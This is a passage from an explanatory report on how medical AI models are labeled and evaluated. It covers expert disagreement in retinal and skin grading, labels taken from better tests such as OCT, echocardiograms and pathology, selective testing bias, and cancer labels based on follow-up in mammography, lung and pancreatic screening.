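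In the OpenAI experiments, researchers needed true labels to find the best time to stop training. The retinal study suggests that a small number of better labels can serve a similar purpose. It is unclear how much the better labels contributed, because the team also enlarged the training set and changed the network's design.

The final model performed about as well as individual specialists. Its weighted kappa against the panel, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalizes large differences more heavily, was 0.84. The three specialists, who had helped set the panel's standard, individually scored between 0.80 and 0.91, and the three general ophthalmologists scored between 0.80 and 0.84. Each group's majority vote agreed with the panel more often than the model did. The model differed from the panel on 257 of 1,813 photographs, compared with 193 for the ophthalmologists' majority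 and 113 for the specialists' majority.

This is compatible with the model's high sensitivity. The model caught far more disease than any specialist working alone, but the team had set a low threshold to avoid missing disease, and the model also raised many more false alarms. In 53 of its 56 errors of two or more grades, it graded the case too severely.

### Predicting where doctors will disagree

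Instead of trying to resolve disagreement, Raghu and colleagues trained models to predict it, so that a clinic could send the most contentious cases for a second opinion. They scored each photograph by the chance that two grades drawn at random from those it had received would differ:

disagreement = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of each grade)

If two doctors say "none" and one says "moderate," the score is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.44. If all three agree, it is zero.

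Raghu and colleagues proved that training an ordinary model to predict the spread of grades, then calculating disagreement from its output, overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two photographs look identical to the model, but the patients' histories lead every doctor to grade the first "none" and the second "moderate." The doctors never disagree, but the model gives each grade a 50% chance for both photographs and so predicts a disagreement of 0.5. A model trained directly on the disagreement scores would correctly predict zero.

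In practice the direct method was only slightly better. Its AUROC for predicting which photographs doctors would disagree on was 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best version of the indirect method. The team also ranked photographs by how far individual grades strayed from an adjudicated grade. The direct method's ranking was about as good as one based on five doctors' grades, and the indirect method's was about as good as one based on four.

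These results show that disagreement depends partly on what is in the image, so doctors' errors are not spread evenly like the errors in the digit experiment. They do not show that the errors are systematic. Doctors might predictably disagree about a blurred photograph because each is guessing, and their errors would still average out if they went in both directions. Krause and colleagues did find errors that mostly went in one direction, which averaging does not remove. In their study, adjudication raised the specialists' majority grade far more often than it lowered it.

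Predicted disagreement can still expose some mistakes that a majority vote would hide. Among photographs that most doctors had graded as free of retinopathy, the best direct model distinguished those that a panel later graded as diseased from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.846. This test counted only disease that the panel recognized.

### Scoring against an uncertain answer

Sometimes experts cannot settle on an answer because the image does not contain enough information. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this inherent uncertainty from annotation uncertainty, which comes from mistakes, inexperience or poor labeling tools. More or better graders can reduce annotation uncertainty, but not inherent uncertainty.

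They studied a dataset in which dermatologists had looked at photographs of skin problems and listed the most likely of 419 conditions. Six dermatologists reviewed one growth. Those who listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, ranked it anywhere from first to third, and at least one left it out. Several favored hemangioma, a harmless cluster of blood vessels. Researchers usually combine such lists into a single top diagnosis and mark a model right or wrong against it.

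Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the lists. Each draw has its own top diagnosis, and a classifier's score is the share of draws whose top diagnosis is among the classifier's three guesses. On this growth, a classifier that listed both hemangioma and melanoma scored 100%, while one that left out melanoma scored 70%. Under a second statistical model of how dermatologists make their lists, the classifier that left out melanoma scored 52%.

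At least a quarter of the cases had a substantially uncertain top diagnosis. Across the whole test set, accuracy varied by up to four percentage points depending on which labels were drawn, enough to change which of two similar classifiers looks better. The result also depends on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues could not determine the right level of trust from the data, so they reported results for a range of levels.

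Two dermatologists who reviewed the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement among graders to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. This was a small, informal exercise, but it suggests that hiring more graders would have left much of the uncertainty in place.

When experts disagree about the answers, a weak model can also score about as well as an expert. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures expert certainty as the share of experts who choose the majority answer. If that share is 60%, a similar expert can expect to score about 60%, and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 such cases. Someone flipping a coin can expect 50%, so the gap between experts and coin-flippers closes as certainty falls toward 50%.

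The team tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference standard. They compared three other radiologists with general-purpose AI models, including Google's Gemini 3. The table shows how often each correctly reported whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker.

| Radiologists who agreed on the answer | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
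|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The model nearly matched the radiologists on the disputed X-rays but was far behind them on the clear ones. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting results by expert agreement whenever overall scores fall below 80%. This advice also applies to studies in which physicians grade chatbots' answers and often disagree.

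Skin images show a similar pattern in one dataset but not in another. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports how often a model's or a dermatologist's top three guesses included the correct condition. In the first dataset, dermatologists did better than the model (91.5% to 81.6%) where all three members of a panel had agreed, but slightly worse (61.6% to 63.0%) where all three had differed. In the second, dermatologists led by at least 11 points at every level of agreement.

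Splitting the results has a drawback, because experts can agree and still be wrong. Radiologists with similar training will score well on unanimous cases even if they all learned the same mistake. In Elangovan and colleagues' analysis of about 200,000 German mammograms, the stand-in for a human reader was an answer drawn at random from the same answers that had defined the reference standard. The scoring was therefore circular, so wherever the original readers agreed, the stand-in automatically scored 100%, whether or not the patient had cancer.

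### What consensus cannot reveal

All these methods learn about errors from differences between experts. If three graders all call the same 1,000 eyes healthy, their grades are the same whether none of the eyes is diseased or 50 are. A vote, a reliability estimate and a model of each doctor would all record 1,000 healthy eyes, and a model of disagreement would rank them among the least worrying.

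Such shared errors appear to exist. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines skin images that both neural networks and dermatologists repeatedly misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded labels fell from a kappa of 0.61 on ordinary images to 0.08 on these. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. The two kinds of agreement were measured with different versions of kappa, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the dermatologists' agreement was on wrong answers.

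Shared errors may also affect some patients more than others. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examines a dataset in which annotators recorded the visible features of skin diseases. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that annotators recorded redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. Two comparison features, raised bumps and scaling, showed no clear difference. Redness may be less visible on dark skin, or annotators may have learned to recognize it mainly on light skin. In either case, a second annotator with the same training would probably leave it out too, and the two would appear to confirm each other.

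Krause and colleagues' panel faced a similar limit in diagnosing macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina. Diagnosing it properly usually requires stereoscopic images or a 3D scan. The panel had only flat photographs, so it looked for hard exudates, bright deposits that often accompany the swelling. The specialists at first used different rules for how close to the center a deposit had to be. They agreed on one rule after discussion, but they still couldn't determine whether the retina was actually swollen.

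## Studies that take labels from a better test

The specialists who graded macular edema from flat photographs could not tell whether the retina was swollen, but a 3D scan can show it. Developers can find patients who had both tests, label each photograph with the result of the scan, and train a model to predict that result from the photograph. Once trained, the model needs only the photograph, which is the cheaper test.

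A model built this way can outperform people who read the cheap test, because its labels contain none of their mistakes, even the ones they all share. The method works only if the cheap test picks up some sign of the disease, and developers may not know whether it does until they try.

### Retinal swelling in flat photographs

Doctors can detect diabetic macular edema by measuring the thickness of the retina on a cross-section produced by optical coherence tomography (OCT). Screening programs rarely have the equipment, so they look for hard exudates near the center of the retina instead, but these are a poor guide to edema. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2018) cites one study in which only 42% of patients with exudates had edema on OCT, and another in which a third of eyes with edema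 showed no such signs in a photograph.

The team, which included researchers at Google and doctors at Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, collected 7,072 photographs from the hospital's retina clinic, each paired with an OCT scan of the same eye. They labeled an eye as having edema if its retina was at least 250 micrometers thick at the center. They trained a neural network on 6,039 of the photographs and tested it on the other 1,033, which came from different patients. The network took only photographs as input. Three retina specialists also graded the test photographs.

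| | Model | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 82–85% |
| Specificity | 80% | 45–50% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 36–38% |
| False alarms per 1,000 photographs | about 146 | about 364–400 |

The last row is calculated from the specificities and the share of test eyes that had edema (27.2%). The model found as many cases as the specialists, with fewer than half as many false alarms. When the team instead set the model to match the specialists' specificity, it caught 96% of cases. The model's missed cases were also more often borderline, with 35% less than 25 micrometers over the cutoff, compared with 17% of the specialists' missed cases.

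Part of this gap comes from the rule the specialists had to use, but requiring exudates to be closer to the center, or allowing them farther away, did not close it. The comparison also slightly favors the model because the team chose the model's threshold on the test images to match the specialists' sensitivity, while a clinic would have to set it in advance. The AUROC of 0.89 does not depend on the threshold.

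On a second dataset of 990 American photographs, the model had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%, compared with 55% and 79% for trained graders. The model's lead in specificity shrank from at least 30 points to 12, and both the model and the graders missed over 40% of the edema at these thresholds. These results are hard to explain because both the patients and the label had changed. A different machine had measured the average thickness of a central area instead of the thickness at a single point, with a cutoff of 300 micrometers. The dataset also included eyes with earlier laser treatment or other retinal conditions, which the team had excluded in Bangkok. Only 7.8% of the eyes in this dataset had edema.

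No human could say what the model was using, so the team tested which part of the photograph held the information. They blacked out everything except a circle of a chosen size, then trained and tested a new model on what remained. They centered the circle on either the fovea, the center of sharp vision, or the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Circles centered on the fovea gave an AUROC of 0.75 with a radius of a quarter of the optic disc's width, and above 0.85 with a radius of one disc width, about as good as with the whole photograph. Circles centered on the optic disc needed a radius of 2.5 disc widths to pass 0.8, and a circle that large reaches roughly as far as the fovea.

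Edema thickens the retina around the fovea, so the signal is in the area the disease affects. This makes some shortcuts less likely, such as a mark at the edge of the image that happens to be more common in sicker patients. But the cropping does not show which feature the model uses, and it would not remove a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as color or sharpness.

### Structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram

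An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and costs little. It does not show the heart's valves or the thickness of its walls, so cardiologists examine those with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan. EchoNext, a model developed at Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, estimates from an ECG whether an echocardiogram would find structural heart disease. Its developers trained it on more than a million ECGs paired with echocardiograms. They labeled a patient as having the disease if the echocardiogram showed a problem such as weak pumping, a thickened wall, or moderate or severe valve disease.

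Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, review the comparison of EchoNext with cardiologists. Thirteen cardiologists read 150 ECGs given only each patient's age, sex and standard measurements, then read them again with EchoNext's risk score.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists alone | 64.0% | 61.1% | 66.1% |
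| Cardiologists shown EchoNext's score | 69.2% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
| EchoNext alone | 77.3% | 72.6% | 80.7% |

Cardiologists do not normally diagnose valve disease from an ECG, and here they could not examine the patient or read the history. The result therefore shows that the ECG contains information that cardiologists do not extract, but not that the model is the better diagnostician. These limits do not explain the middle row as easily, because cardiologists who could see the model's score would have done better by adopting it. They probably had no good way to judge when to overrule it. Pierre Elias, who led the project, told Physics World that he has read more than 10,000 ECGs and cannot see in them what the model detects.

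The FDA cleared EchoNext in June 2026, according to NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), which has invested in the company Elias founded to sell the model. Similar ECG models have found more disease in randomized trials, but the trials have not yet shown that patients live longer.

The developers also released a public dataset of 100,000 ECGs and a model built on it, EchoNext-Mini, so that others could check the approach. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested this model, without retraining it, on 45,878 patients from a Boston hospital. Its AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' own test set. For individual conditions, the AUROC ranged from 0.679 for a thickened heart wall to 0.837 for weakness of the right ventricle. It also fell with age, from 0.773 in patients under 65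 to 0.732 in those 80 and older.

The model ranked patients well but badly overstated their risk of particular conditions. It gave patients an average 39% chance of moderate or greater fluid around the heart, a condition recorded in 0.6% of them. The same thing happened on the developers' data, so the new hospital was not the cause. The model's outputs behaved as though each condition were about as common as its absence. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected this with a single adjustment:

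corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of training cases with the condition. For a condition found in 5% of training cases, the adjustment is −2.94. A score of 0.40 has log-odds of −0.41, so the corrected log-odds are −3.35, or a risk of about 3%. The overall score for any structural disease needed almost no correction.

Isleyen and Bulut (2026) question what the label means in a letter about this validation, *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*. Otabor and colleagues accepted echocardiograms done up to a year after the ECG. A scan done the next day shows whether disease was present at the time of the ECG, but one done ten months later may show disease that developed after the ECG or miss disease that doctors had treated. The median gap was only two days, and about three-quarters of patients had their scan within 15 days.

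Otabor and colleagues had found nearly the same AUROC whether they allowed gaps of up to 30, 90, 180 or 365 days. Isleyen and Bulut point out in their letter that each longer window contains all the patients in the shorter ones. Most patients were therefore in every window, and even a poor result among the few with long gaps would barely have changed the overall AUROC. Isleyen and Bulut ask for separate results by length of gap, but do not claim that the validation was wrong.

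### Pancreatic cancer on scans without contrast

Radiologists usually look for pancreatic cancer on CT scans that use an injected dye, called contrast, to make tumors stand out. Many patients have CT scans without contrast for other reasons, but radiologists had long considered it impossible to identify the cancer on them. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (2023), Cao, Xia and colleagues built a model called PANDA to do this, using scans of 3,208 patients from a specialist center in Shanghai.

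PANDA learned from two better tests. Pathologists had identified every tumor or other lesion by examining tissue after surgery. A radiologist had outlined the lesions on contrast scans of the same patients, and software aligned these with the patients' non-contrast scans to transfer the outlines, from which the model learned where the lesions were. Patients labeled healthy had no sign of pancreatic disease two years later.

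The team tested PANDA on 291 other patients from the center. The table covers pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common and most lethal form of pancreatic cancer. The readers' averages are calculated from the reported differences between their results and the model's.

| | Scan | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | No contrast | 93% | 97% |
| 33 radiologists | No contrast | 59% | 91% |
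| The same radiologists, shown PANDA's output | No contrast | 79% | 94% |
| 15 pancreatic imaging specialists | Contrast | 80% | 97% |

The last row is the most informative because the specialists had the better scan and the model still caught more cancers at about the same specificity. A model trained on specialists' readings of contrast scans would have had little chance of doing that, because it would have learned to label scans with cancers they missed as healthy. The pathology labels included those cancers. As with EchoNext, doctors who saw the model's output improved but remained less accurate than the model alone.

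This test was easier than clinical practice in one respect, because 60% of the patients had a lesion and surgeons had operated on all of those lesions. The team therefore ran PANDA on the scans of 16,420 consecutive patients, 44 of whom had the cancer. PANDA identified 95.5% of those 44 with a specificity of 99.8%, and 56% of the patients it flagged for this cancer had it. The true sensitivity could be lower, because the reference standard was mostly the diagnosis that patients had received in ordinary care. If both doctors and PANDA missed a cancer, the study would have counted that patient's pancreas as healthy.

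PANDA also found 26 lesions that doctors had missed at first, though only one was this type of cancer and half were cysts. Doctors had already found eight of the 26 during later care. The team invited the other patients for an MRI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Only one came, and that patient had a small neuroendocrine tumor, which surgeons removed.

After retraining on its false alarms, the model reached a specificity of 99.9% on another 4,110 patients, not counting flags that turned out to be other abnormalities in or near the pancreas. Cao and colleagues estimate that even at this specificity, screening 100,000 adults in the general population, 13 of whom have the cancer, would correctly flag 11 and wrongly flag about 100.

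A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has been testing PANDA on routine scans since November 2024. The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear* reports that by early 2026 it had analyzed more than 180,000 scans and detected around two dozen cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. The patients had come in with complaints such as bloating or nausea. The model can therefore find cancers outside the center that built it, but these counts don't show how many it missed or whether finding them early extended anyone's life. Outside experts interviewed in Oman Observer's *AI is finding deadly tumours that doctors might miss* doubted that scans without contrast could be as informative as other imaging.

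### Patients who never get the better test

All three models were trained on patients selected for the better test or for surgery. This selection can distort a model even if every label is correct.

Suppose 1,000 emergency patients look identical in the hospital's records. The physician sees that 100 of them are pale and sweating, tests those 100 for a blocked coronary artery, and finds blockages in 40. Nine of the other 900 also have a blockage, which nobody finds. A model trained on the tested patients will predict a 40% risk for anyone with this record. The true risk is 4.9% for the whole group and 1% for those the physician did not test.

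The distortion comes from the sweating, which affected the decision to test but is missing from the data. If physicians chose patients using only information the model also has, the model would estimate risk correctly for patients like those tested, although it might have few examples of some kinds of patients. In practice, selection usually also depends on information the model lacks. For example, a patient with blurred vision is more likely to reach a retina clinic than one with a similar photograph and no symptoms.

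Testing the model on more referred patients does not show how well it would work in unreferred ones. In the validation by Otabor and colleagues, every patient had been sent for an echocardiogram, and 47.2% had structural heart disease. At that rate, EchoNext's sensitivity and specificity in the comparison with cardiologists would give a positive predictive value of about 77%. If 10% of patients had the disease, the predictive value would be about 29%, assuming sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. They might not, because unreferred patients probably have milder disease.

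The most direct solution is to give the better test to people the model flags. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that EchoNext's developers did this in a small pilot, and 73% of the high-risk participants had previously unrecognized heart disease. The developers also ran the model on past ECGs from more than 84,000 patients with no earlier heart imaging, and concluded that it could have flagged nearly 2,000 cases that doctors missed. The pilot provides actual test results, but the larger figure must be an estimate because patients who weren't scanned have no confirmed diagnosis.

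### Heart attack testing without the missing results

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), the emergency-department study that found both needless and missed heart attack tests, also makes the most careful attempt of the studies in this report to deal with selective labels. It used records of 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital. Physicians had tested for a blockage in only 2.9% of those visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment for a blockage, using 16,405 facts known when the patient arrived, and then applied it to patients who were not in its training data.

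The study could examine over-testing directly because tested patients have results. On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which looks worthwhile by the usual American standards. But the cost was about $46,000 for the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk and more than $1.3 million for the 20% with the lowest. Of all tests, 62% were in groups where a year of life saved cost more than $150,000.

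Under-testing was harder to establish. If the model's predictions held for untested patients, testing those at high risk in the evaluation data would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times the 266 that physicians found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible and showed that one reason for it was that the model lacked information physicians had. Physicians see an ECG before deciding on further tests, but the main model did not use ECGs because many patients had none on record. When the researchers added the ECG for patients who had one, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

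The researchers used the model only to identify groups of patients who might have needed a test, and judged the physicians by what happened to those patients over the next month. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% of patients had adverse events. This group made up only 0.15% of untested patients, but the rate also exceeded the 2% guideline threshold in other high-risk groups.

Physicians might still have recognized the danger but judged a patient too frail for invasive treatment. They would then normally have ordered at least an ECG or a blood test for heart damage, which are cheap and guide other care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked only at patients without these tests. Among those at highest risk, 4.3% of patients without an ECG and 6.6% of patients without the blood test had an adverse event within 30 days. Both rates are lower than in the full high-risk group, so physicians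 did know something useful about whom to leave untested, but both are still well above 2%.

High-risk patients died less often on shifts that tested more, which is evidence that testing itself helps. For each patient, the researchers calculated how often the staff on that shift tested everyone else, a rate largely unrelated to that patient's own health. This method provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested. It also leaves the extent of undertesting uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, the number of additional patients who should have been tested was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number who were tested.

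The shifts also showed that telling physicians to test less would be a poor remedy. On the shifts with the least testing, physicians tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the shifts with the most testing, but they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that better targeting would reduce the total number of tests by 47%, and that 29% of the worthwhile tests would go to patients whom physicians currently don't test.

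The physicians' errors were systematic. The simple model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted blockages used 224. Physicians also gave too much weight to chest pain, the classic symptom. Training on test results instead of physicians' decisions kept these errors out of the labels. The main findings come from one hospital, although national Medicare claims, which are less detailed, showed a similar mix of over-testing and under-testing.

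### Experts still read the better test

A better test gives the expert more information, but someone still has to turn it into a label. In the Bangkok study, two doctors measured retinal thickness by hand on the scans, and a senior specialist checked their work on a random 5% of patients. The cutoff of 250 micrometers was a convention, but raising it to 280 or 300 left the model's results similar or better, so the finding does not depend on the exact cutoff.

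The echocardiogram labels leave more room for error. They come from clinicians' interpretations, which could have their own biases (AJMC, 2025). They also depend on what clinicians write down. EchoNext's developers counted blank fields as healthy, and their chart review found this almost always correct at hospitals where staff usually filled the fields in. In the Boston data, staff had graded aortic valve leakage in only a minority of patients. The model's AUROC for this condition was 0.730 with blanks counted as healthy and 0.634 among patients with a recorded grade. Otabor and colleagues treat the two figures as bounds. The first is probably too high because patients without a grade tend to be easy cases, and the second is probably too low because clinicians tend to grade a valve when they already suspect a problem.

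In the heart attack study, a test counted as positive if the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days of the visit, so the label recorded a cardiologist's decision to treat. A cardiologist who inserted stents too readily would have created false positives. These would make testing look more useful than it was, so they cannot explain the finding that physicians tested too much. The evidence that physicians also tested too little comes from later heart problems and deaths, not from this label.

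## Studies that take labels from later cancer diagnoses and deaths

If a patient never had a better test, developers can take the label from what happened to the patient later. For example, if a radiologist read a mammogram as normal in 2015 and doctors found cancer in the same breast in 2016, developers can label the 2015 image as a cancer that the radiologist may have missed. These labels can correct the radiologist without anyone rereading the image, but they depend on how long after the image developers keep checking for a diagnosis.

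### What the length of follow-up does to a label

Suppose doctors find a woman's cancer 30 months after a radiologist cleared her mammogram. A study with one year of follow-up labels her healthy and counts the radiologist's reading as correct, while a study with three years labels her as having cancer and counts the same reading as wrong. A slow-growing tumor was probably present on the first image, but a fast-growing one may not have existed yet. Short follow-up therefore leaves some missed cancers labeled as healthy, and long follow-up labels some scans as cancer even though the cancer began later.

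Many of the added cases are interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screen and the next scheduled one, usually because the woman notices a symptom. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography studies, reports a cancer prevalence of 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.71% to 1.22% in those that also counted interval cancers from one or two years of follow-up.

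A 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed British women for 39 months. The first radiologist to read each mammogram detected 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women, or 43.7% of the total, which implies a total of about 17 per 1,000. Some of these cancers must have appeared after the mammogram, so the 43.7% figure understates the share of visible tumors that the radiologists detected.

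Long follow-up also gives the model a different task from the radiologist's. The radiologist had to decide whether to call the woman back now, while a model trained on three-year labels learns to predict whether she will be diagnosed with cancer within three years. Such a model can score higher than the radiologist partly by identifying women at high risk, even if it detects no tumor that the radiologist missed.

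### Google's mammography study

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), by Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google, reported the system's first large test. The team counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of screening in Britain, where women are screened every three years, or within 27 months in the United States, where screening is more frequent. Each window covered the time to the next screen plus three months. They compared the model with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary care.

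| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the test set | 3,097 | 25,856 |
| Follow-up | 27 months | 39 months |
| Reduction in false alarms, compared with the original reader | 5.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Reduction in missed cancers, compared with the original reader | 9.4 points | 2.7 points |

British clinics have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the table compares the model with the first. Against the second reader and the clinic's final decision, the team showed only that the model was not worse by more than five percentage points. The gains were larger in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads alone. A version trained only on British images also beat the American readers, by 3.5 percentage points on false alarms and 8.1 on missed cancers, so the model had not simply learned the practices of one health system.

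The original readers had some advantages. They could see earlier mammograms and the woman's history, while the model saw only the latest images. Their decisions also determined who had a biopsy, so if the model flagged a tumor that they had cleared, and nobody found it during follow-up, the study counted a false alarm. The long follow-up favored the model, since the readers were not trying to predict cancers two or three years ahead.

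McKinney and colleagues also had six American radiologists read 500 of the American cases. The model's AUROC was 11.5 points higher than the radiologists' average. The radiologists and the model read the same cases under controlled conditions, but cancer was far more common in the set than in a clinic, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) soon complained, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, that nobody outside Google could check the paper, because the team had released no code and had left out basic training settings, including the learning rate for two of the model's three networks. They called the result "a promotion of a closed technology." They argued that if privacy prevented Google from sharing the images, Google could at least share the model's predictions and the labels.

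McKinney and colleagues published the missing settings and replied that researchers could apply for access to the British images. They said the American images belonged to a hospital system, that most of the unreleased code only managed data and Google's own computers, and that releasing a medical device without regulatory oversight could endanger patients. These are reasonable grounds for withholding the model, but they don't fully address the request for predictions and labels, which outsiders could have used to recalculate the results under other definitions of a missed cancer.

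The 2026 evaluation is better evidence about the technology, although it tested a later version. On 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, the model's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, the model detected about 1.8 more cancers and raised nine more false alarms than the first reader. The team then ran the model at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the threshold for flagging a case.

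### Predicting breast and lung cancer from normal-looking scans

Other developers set out to predict future cancer from the start. Mirai, which Adam Yala and colleagues published in 2021, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over each of the next five years from a standard set of four mammograms. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*, the developers trained it on 210,819 exams from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

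Mirai calculates a baseline score and a separate addition for every year:

risk by year k = σ(b + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ),

where σ converts the total into a probability and no h can be negative. The estimated risk therefore never falls as the period gets longer. This design also copes with incomplete follow-up. If a woman leaves the hospital after three cancer-free years, training uses her labels for years one to three and ignores years four and five.

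Researchers usually score such models with the concordance index (C-index). It measures how often, in pairs of patients where one is known to have developed cancer earlier, the model gave that patient the higher risk. As with the AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a C-index of 0.76 to 0.81 for Mirai in test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk* describes a later test by Mirai's developers on 128,793 mammograms from 62,185 patients at seven hospitals in five countries.

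These scores reflect both detecting existing cancers and predicting future ones, because a cancer diagnosed a few months after the mammogram was probably already there. A similar model in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* had an AUROC of 0.90 for cancer within one year but 0.78 to 0.84 for longer periods. Arasu and colleagues (2023) removed many of the easy cases by testing Mirai only on mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. Its five-year AUROC was 0.67, according to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*. The Tyrer–Cuzick model, a standard risk calculator based largely on family and medical history, scored 0.61.

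In the same comparison, three models trained only to detect existing cancers scored between 0.63 and 0.65, almost as high as Mirai's score. Much of Mirai's performance may therefore come from detecting small tumors that radiologists overlooked, or the detection models may respond to tissue that is likely to become cancerous. A patient with an overlooked tumor needs a biopsy, while a patient with tissue likely to become cancerous needs more frequent screening. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* notes that it isn't clear why Mirai performs well.

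Mirai has also done worse in some new settings. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a C-index of 0.63 among Mexican women and 0.55 on one make of scanner. The second estimate was too imprecise to rule out a much better result. Women in Mirai's high-risk group still had nearly three times the cancer risk of the others.

Sybil predicts lung cancer risk over six years from one low-dose CT scan. Mikhael and colleagues (2023) trained it on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American trial of CT screening in heavy smokers. Its AUROC for predicting cancer within a year was 0.92 on other scans from the trial, 0.86 at a Boston hospital and 0.94 at a hospital in Taiwan.

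Sybil's performance in independent studies depends heavily on the patients. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*, which covered 10,573 screening scans, reported a one-year AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes. At six years it was 0.87 for women but 0.79 for men, even though most of the patients in the training data were men. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, the one-year AUROC was only 0.666. All of those patients had a lung nodule that had not gone away, so Sybil could not raise its AUROC by ranking patients with nodules above patients without them. Many of the scans also used contrast, unlike Sybil's training scans, but excluding the contrast scans raised the AUROC only to 0.678.

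### CT scans from before a pancreatic cancer diagnosis

Cao and colleagues trained PANDA on scans of pancreatic tumors that surgeons later removed. Two projects published in 2026 used earlier scans, taken 3 to 36 months before the cancer was diagnosed.

A team led from the Mayo Clinic trained REDMOD directly on such scans. Radiologists had found nothing suspicious on any of them. The model combines 40 measurements of the pancreas's texture into a risk score. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* reports a test on 63 patients who later developed the cancer and 430 who did not. REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the future cancers, while two abdominal radiologists rereading the scans flagged 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68.0% and 23.0%, though these came from few patients.

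The outside hospitals supplied only scans from people without cancer, so those scans could test the model's specificity but not whether it finds cancers at other hospitals. The patients who developed cancer were also older than the comparison group despite matching, with average ages of 69 and 64 according to BMJ Group. The pancreas changes with age, so age could account for some of the difference in texture.

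False alarms are a larger obstacle to using the model. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* reports a specificity of 81.1%. Suppose doctors scan 1,000 people whose three-year risk of pancreatic cancer is 3%, such as patients with certain forms of new diabetes. REDMOD would flag about 22 of the 30 who will develop it and 183 of the 970 who won't, so about 11% of the people flagged would develop the cancer. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) gives a similar figure, 12 to 15%. A risk that high might justify closer monitoring, but GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that doctors have no agreed procedure for following up a flag when no tumor is visible. REDMOD was still experimental in August 2026, and a prospective study was in preparation.

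The other project, *Early and Prediagnostic Detection of Pancreatic Cancer from Computed Tomography* (Li, Bassi and colleagues, 2026), used scans from before diagnosis to test a model but not to train it. The team trained the model, ePAI, on ordinary contrast scans of 1,598 patients. Pathologists had confirmed the tumors after surgery, and two years of follow-up had confirmed that the controls were healthy. The team tested ePAI on scans taken before diagnosis from 159 other patients whose cancers radiologists had originally missed. It flagged 75 of these patients, a median of 347 days before diagnosis.

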